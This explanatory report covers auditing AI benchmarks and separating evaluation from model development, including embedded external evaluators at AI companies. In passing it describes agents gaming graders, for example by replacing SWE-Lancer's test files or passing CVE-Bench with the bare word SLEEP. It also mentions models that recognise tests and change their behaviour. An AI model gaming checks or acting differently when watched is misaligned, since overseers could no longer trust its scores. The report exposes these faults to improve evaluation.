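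An index of zero isn't always a problem. The shop may want to keep an easy refund item that every model passes, as a check that nothing has broken. An item that no model passes is more suspicious. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails an item on every one of many attempts, the item is usually broken.

### Item response theory

The discrimination index ignores the models in the middle. *Item response theory*, which psychometricians developed for exams, uses every model's result. It estimates an ability for each model and a curve for each item, which gives the probability that a model of a certain ability will match the key. The four-parameter version of the curve is

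P = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The steepness *a* determines how quickly the probability changes with ability. Very weak models match the key with probability *c*, and very strong ones with probability *d*.

Suppose an invented item has four options, with *a* = 2, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.25 and *d* = 1. A fairly weak model with an ability of −1 has a 34% chance of matching the key, and a fairly strong one with an ability of 1 has a 91% chance. If the key is wrong and *d* is 0, the weak model's chance falls to 22% and the strong model's to 3%. A hard item with a correct key looks different, because it has a high *b* and the very best models still pass it.

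In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used this to search for wrong answer keys. They fitted each item's curve twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the item if 0 fitted better. They used answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks. Four of these test whether a model can pick the best of several responses, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of mathematics or science. They flagged 874 of the 19,164 items they could analyse this way.

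To check the flags, they had GPT-5.4 weigh other models' arguments for and against each key. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be wrong or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving out matters of opinion, it judged 95% to be wrong. These are good results for a method that needs only a table of passes and failures. But 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items is about 550, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones, so by GPT-5.4's labels the method missed around four in ten of the doubtful items.

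Land and Bikel confirmed some of this by reading every item with a strong signal, except those in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They thought GPT-5.4 had identified many faults accurately but had sometimes defended an answer key when the choice was a matter of taste. They also read 27 items that couldn't be assessed with the curves because every generative model had failed them. They judged that 22 had wrong keys and the other five were matters of taste, which supports Anthropic's advice about items that no model passes.

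Some faults needed no expertise to spot. One question says that two neighbours each eat four apples a day and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the answer key says 150, and 240 isn't among the options. The error came from GSM8K, the older benchmark that supplied the question. Anyone who converts an old test into a new one should have someone solve the items again, even if the source is well known.

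The analysis also flagged six of its 165 GPQA Diamond questions. Land and Bikel counted these as false alarms because GPQA only includes questions that two independent experts answered correctly. They thought weaker models were guessing on these questions while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong option. Land and Bikel didn't have the specialist knowledge to judge the questions themselves, so one or two may actually be faulty.

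The method needs results from many models. With all 114 models, GPT-5.4 classified 98 of the top 100 flagged questions as having wrong answer keys. That number fell to about 85 with 15 models and 71 with seven. The shop might test three or four models, which is far too few. Anyone who maintains a public benchmark can collect enough results and repeat the analysis as new models arrive.

Wrong keys can also help reviewers spot possible problems in how a model was trained. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on the tests of choosing between responses, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel couldn't check because the training data isn't public.

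### How far to trust a flag

The choice of models can greatly change how many items are flagged. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, used a related method that doesn't estimate ability. They ranked six models from weakest to strongest, ran each item 20 times on each model, and flagged items on which stronger models were less accurate by more than chance would explain. They tried three sets of models on six benchmarks. On GPQA they flagged between 48% and 58% of the items. On GSM8K they flagged 4% with one set and 28% with another.

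It is hard to believe that half of GPQA is faulty. Many of the models were small and probably did poorly on graduate science, so the slightly better ones may have chosen more convincing wrong answers. Hu and colleagues present the flags as reasons for a closer look and show one case with a content or scoring problem from each benchmark, but they don't report how many flags people confirmed. Deleting every flagged item would probably remove many good ones.

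In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) used item response theory to look for items on which one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, did better than other models of equal ability. They then rescored five benchmarks using only the half of the items where this difference was smallest, keeping the same mix of topics and difficulty.

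The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the benchmarks, models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places 31% to 47% of the time. Removing half of the items at random typically reversed only 11% to 25% of such pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the careful selection had no more effect than random removal.

Zheng and Yang don't claim that the items they left out are faulty. One model family may be better at a certain kind of question, and people would have to decide whether that kind belongs in the test. Until they do, a lead of less than one point is poor evidence that one model is better than another.

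### Checklists

A checklist can reveal problems that item statistics can't, such as a benchmark's makers running each model only once or reporting results that nobody else can reproduce. Reuel and colleagues applied their 46 criteria to 24 benchmarks, with at least two of them reviewing each benchmark. They scored each criterion from 0 to 15 and considered an average of 10 reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design but only 6.2 for implementation, which includes working code and protection against models training on the test.

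For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the makers neither repeated their runs nor reported any statistical uncertainty. For 17, they provided no easy way to reproduce the original results, and for another four they provided only a partial one. MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, had the lowest average score at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0.

An evaluation specialist can check most of these criteria without knowing the subject. This makes the checklist practical, but a good mark doesn't establish that a benchmark measures what its makers claim. Reuel and colleagues leave that judgment to domain experts. They also didn't correct any items, so their study can't show how much a model's score would change with better practice.

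Zhu and colleagues' checklist for tests of AI agents has two main requirements. An agent should be able to succeed at a task only if it has the ability in question, and the grader should pass an attempt only if the agent succeeded. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks. Seven broke the first requirement, seven broke the second, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. The researchers then ran experiments to see how much particular faults could affect a score.

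| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | Agents could replace the files that tested their work | A possible 100% without doing any of the jobs |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | The grader ignored irrelevant extra text, and nobody had validated the model that graded some answers | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

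The SWE-Lancer figure is the score an agent could get by cheating, and doesn't show that any published score was wrong by that much. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining code an AI system had already produced, so it is better evidence of a real error.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. In one kind of attack, the agent asks a database a question, tells it to pause if the answer is yes, and learns the answer from the delay. The grader only checked whether the database's log contained the pause command, `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by putting that word anywhere in its request, even if the database never paused. This fault had raised measured performance by about 33 percentage points. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that the repair improved the benchmark.

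Another attack required the agent to make a website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that an agent could contact the server directly, without attacking the website. When they blocked that route, success rates fell by 10%. An evaluation specialist could have noticed the suspicious pass rate without knowing much about security, but only someone who understands the `SLEEP` attack would see that a word in a log doesn't prove the attack worked.

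## Keeping evaluation separate from model development

Reviewers can fix the shop's 200 items and its grader without learning how the shop arrived at the score it reports. The team behind the refund agent may have tried ten versions and reported only the best score, or rerun the test after each disappointing result. Honest people do both, usually for reasons that seem good at the time. The obvious remedy is to have someone outside the team choose the items, hold them or publish the results, but an outsider will usually know less about the model.

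### How a stake in the result changes the score

Suppose the shop has two draft tests. The agent scores 82% on one, which consists of routine tickets, and 71% on the other, which has more disputes. Either could be a fair test, depending on what the shop wants to know. But people who have spent six months building the agent will probably find it easier to think of faults in the second. Anthropic warned in an early post about evaluation that people can read too much into any score and imagine progress that hasn't happened. The shop can keep the scores from influencing its choice of test by choosing before anyone sees them.

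Repeating a test until the agent passes has a similar effect. Suppose the agent's true accuracy is 70%, and the shop will launch it if it scores at least 75% on 200 items. The agent has about a 7% chance of passing by luck. If the team tries again with 200 fresh items after each failure, up to five attempts in all, that chance rises to about 30%. There may be a good reason for each new attempt, such as a server timeout, but few people look for timeouts after a pass.

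Developers can also train towards items they know. In another invented case, an agent passes 120 of 200 items, or 60%. An engineer reads the 80 it failed and rewrites its instructions until it passes 170, or 85%. On 200 fresh items it passes 140, or 70%. The agent improved by 10 points, but the other 15 apply only to cases the engineer had read, even though nobody copied an answer. Manheim observes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers often aim at known evaluations implicitly, even when the items never enter the training data.

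The same doubt applies to safety tests. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a training reward for GPT-5, which raises a mild form of this question.

A stake in the result can push a score down as well as up. A company that wants its model to score high on programming may want it to score low on breaking into computer networks, because a high score there could delay a launch. Its testers would then have little reason to keep trying after the model failed a few times.

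### The best of ten

Picking the model variant with the highest score tends to overstate its performance. Suppose a company has ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 60%, and tests each one on a separate sample of items, with a standard error of 2 points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the company can expect the top scorer to get about 63%, even though it is no better than the others.

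| Variants tried | Average gain from luck alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

Suppose a company submits ten equally good variants of its model and publishes only the highest score. If a rival with an equally good model submits only one variant, the company's published score will beat the rival's ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest.

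The gain is smaller when all the variants answer the same items, because an easy set of items raises all their scores. If the errors in any two scores have a correlation of 0.75, the gain halves to about 1.5 points.

Variants usually differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. Suppose their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the error. The top scorer of ten will on average score 4.4 points above the group's true average, and about half of that lead will remain on a second test. Trying ten variants and keeping the best is therefore a sensible way to develop a model, but the company shouldn't publish the score it used to choose the winner. It should test the winner again on fresh items and report that result.

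This matters for any public leaderboard that lets companies test unreleased models in private and publish only the ones they like. The operator can remove the luck by discarding the trial scores and rating the chosen model on new data. A company that runs fifty trials will still have a real advantage over one that runs two, since it has more variants to choose from and learns more about what scores well on the leaderboard. Publishing the number of private trials would at least let readers see this advantage.

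### Degrees of separation

The shop can separate evaluation from development to different degrees, and the right-hand column below is a judgement about what each one leaves unsolved.

| Separation | What it helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A different author | Developers writing only the cases they have already thought of | Developers read the items and train towards them |
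| A held-out set | Training towards particular items | Developers learn from repeated scores on the set |
| A different reporting line | A manager with a launch date choosing the test | The company still decides what to publish |
| A different organisation | The company choosing and grading its own tests | The company controls access, money or redactions |

A held-out set becomes less reliable with use, even if no developer ever sees an item. If the shop's team checks its score on the set after each of ten changes and keeps the version that did best, it is again reporting the best of ten scores. The people who keep the set should therefore limit how often they run it and how much they tell the developers. Google DeepMind's red teamers, for example, pass only high-level findings back to the developers.

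If an AI company pays an outside group to write a benchmark and receives every question and answer, the benchmark isn't held out from that company, even if the company promises not to train on it. Its staff can still use the questions to decide what kind of training data to buy. A better contract would let the outside group keep part of the set private. Anyone could then compare the model's scores on the two parts, and a large difference would need explaining. The experts who write the questions and the people who read the scores should also know from the start who is paying for the benchmark.

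Moving evaluation to another organisation takes more of the choices away from the developer, though not necessarily all of them. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of unreleased models since GPT-4, and describes them as open-ended testing in which the outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered areas such as deception, long autonomous tasks and offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI coordinated the work, so the outside teams wrote the tests but did not choose the areas.

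A company can also choose who tests its models, or do without a tester. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. In NIST's shared tasks, by contrast, one agency judged every participant on the same terms, although participation was also voluntary.

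### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this may be too late and too far removed from the company's work. A model can do harm inside the company long before its public release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and rules, which a test of the finished model doesn't cover. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to do embedded work itself, but GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reaches much the same conclusion.

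In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies committed to hosting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The terms that followed determine who chooses the tests and who controls publication.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work on this basis. Six METR employees received company equipment and office space (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its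 models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from the terms, which give the assessors "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. METR's first job is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI and METR agreed on which run to examine, but METR decides what to look for in it and designs its own experiments.

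Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims, one of which is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

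A further restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Access to records is therefore very important. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs, but if it couldn't see them, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

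Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme and considers all four organisations good choices, but he argues that the programme falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

### What METR could publish

On 5 November, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's research had become. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the process. Over eleven weeks, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including data on computing and benchmark scores. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models for the work.

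METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found a rate 1.9 times the earlier one. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

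METR published the whole range, whereas a company that wanted to look fast or slow could have picked a convincing number from it and published that alone. This is a benefit of having someone else do the analysis, even when the analysis starts from the host's own index.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That seems broader than the categories Anthropic announced in October, perhaps because METR had begun work in August. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't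 discuss.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the missing material. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide it. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence, just as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's. METR has less reason to mislead them, but it could still make a mistake that an outside statistician would have caught.

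Some evidence suggests that METR uses its editorial freedom. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But unlike Anthropic, it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. They disagreed about how to apply a threshold that Anthropic had set. An outsider with more influence might also help set the threshold.

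### The evaluators' own conditions

The evaluators had already said what they wanted. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, published in September. Its five conditions are, in brief:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. The AI company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and doesn't make their pay depend on what they find.
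2. Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding would survive them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments.

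OpenAI's offer of some internal resources appears to fall short of the fifth condition. It is less clear whether Anthropic's redactions complied with the letter. The letter allows a time-limited process to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, as well as privacy, security and public safety, and Anthropic could argue that its redactions met that standard. The letter restricts the reasons for removing evidence but not the amount, so a report could satisfy it while leaving readers very little to check.

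The first condition is hard to reconcile with a commercial market for evaluation. Anthropic and its partner Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has useful knowledge of how people use the models that a specialist evaluator may lack, but it also has an interest in the models being good enough to deploy. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

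### Who pays the independent evaluators

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum meet their own first condition. He traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund many of the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies paid for the groups that judged those companies.

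He shows that these connections exist, but not that any of them changed a finding. He acknowledges this, since his argument is about whether the public can reasonably trust the arrangement. Some connections may even make people more critical. Someone who left an AI company because of its safety record may be harsher than a stranger would be, but people outside the field can't easily tell which former employees left for that reason.

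*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) discusses AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. The standard's employment question covers only whether evaluation staff work for the company or its direct competitors at the same time. It doesn't cover a job that ended last month or an offer for next month. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the correct answer on the checklist was "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures of this. Readers would want to know about the job discussions, but AEF-1 didn't require METR to report them.

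He finds other gaps in AEF-1. It doesn't address the incentive for evaluators to be lenient so that they are invited back, and it doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor of the company under evaluation. For example, Goodfire is assessing OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could continue the assessment.

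Bak-Coleman draws a comparison with medicine, where journals have conflict-of-interest rules because industry has a history of biasing studies. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Two American heart associations let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

A drug company and an AI company have similar opportunities to choose a flattering comparison or leave a poor result unpublished. But outsiders can run a public benchmark on a released model within days, whereas repeating a drug trial requires patients and takes years. Industry funding should therefore do less lasting damage to public benchmarks than to drug trials. Embedded evaluations look more like drug trials. Nobody else can repeat METR's study of Anthropic without the same access, so the evaluators' independence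 matters more.

The heart associations' rule would suit AI evaluation well. A developer or former employee could explain how the model works and how to get the best performance from it. Someone without ties to the developer would choose the test items and write the conclusions.

### What separation costs

Even an independent evaluator with full access can write a poor test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of the new arrangements useful. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

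Separating evaluators from developers makes some tests worse. An outsider knows less about how the model usually behaves and may not get its best performance, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench's original scaffold. Outsiders may also have less time with the model. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and expected that more effort would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

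Weak elicitation is especially serious in tests of dangerous abilities, because people find a low score reassuring. Suppose a model can complete 50% of a set of cyberattacks with good tools and 20% with poor ones, and the company will restrict it if it scores 40% or more. An independent evaluator with poor tools would clear it. The company's own engineers could reveal the problem, but doing so would delay their own launch. It would help if they built the best tools they could for the independent evaluator before either side saw the test items, and if the score were published with a description of those tools.

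Separation also slows evaluation. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least once a quarter. That would be frequent for a published audit, but developers will always need their own tests to decide whether yesterday's change to the training data helped. The shop's engineers could keep 150 refund items for daily work and let a colleague in customer service keep another 50 for launch decisions, though 50 are too few to show small differences.

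The last drawback is that the people who could act on the results may ignore them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines 449 reports on leading models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. In those reports, 179 findings met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

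That definition is demanding, because a company may have fixed a fault quietly or without giving credit, so the share of findings that companies actually ignored could be much lower. The study also doesn't compare outside findings with those of in-house testers, whose warnings companies sometimes override too, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. But if evaluators can't tell whether a company acted, they don't know whether their next test should look for the same fault.

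Apollo Research acknowledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. One way to increase that influence is to agree on the consequences before the test. For example, the head of customer service could commit the shop to keeping a person in charge of all refunds until the agent handles at least 95% of a held-out set of disputes correctly. If the agent then scores 88% a week before Christmas, the colleague who ran the test won't have to persuade anyone that the score is too low.
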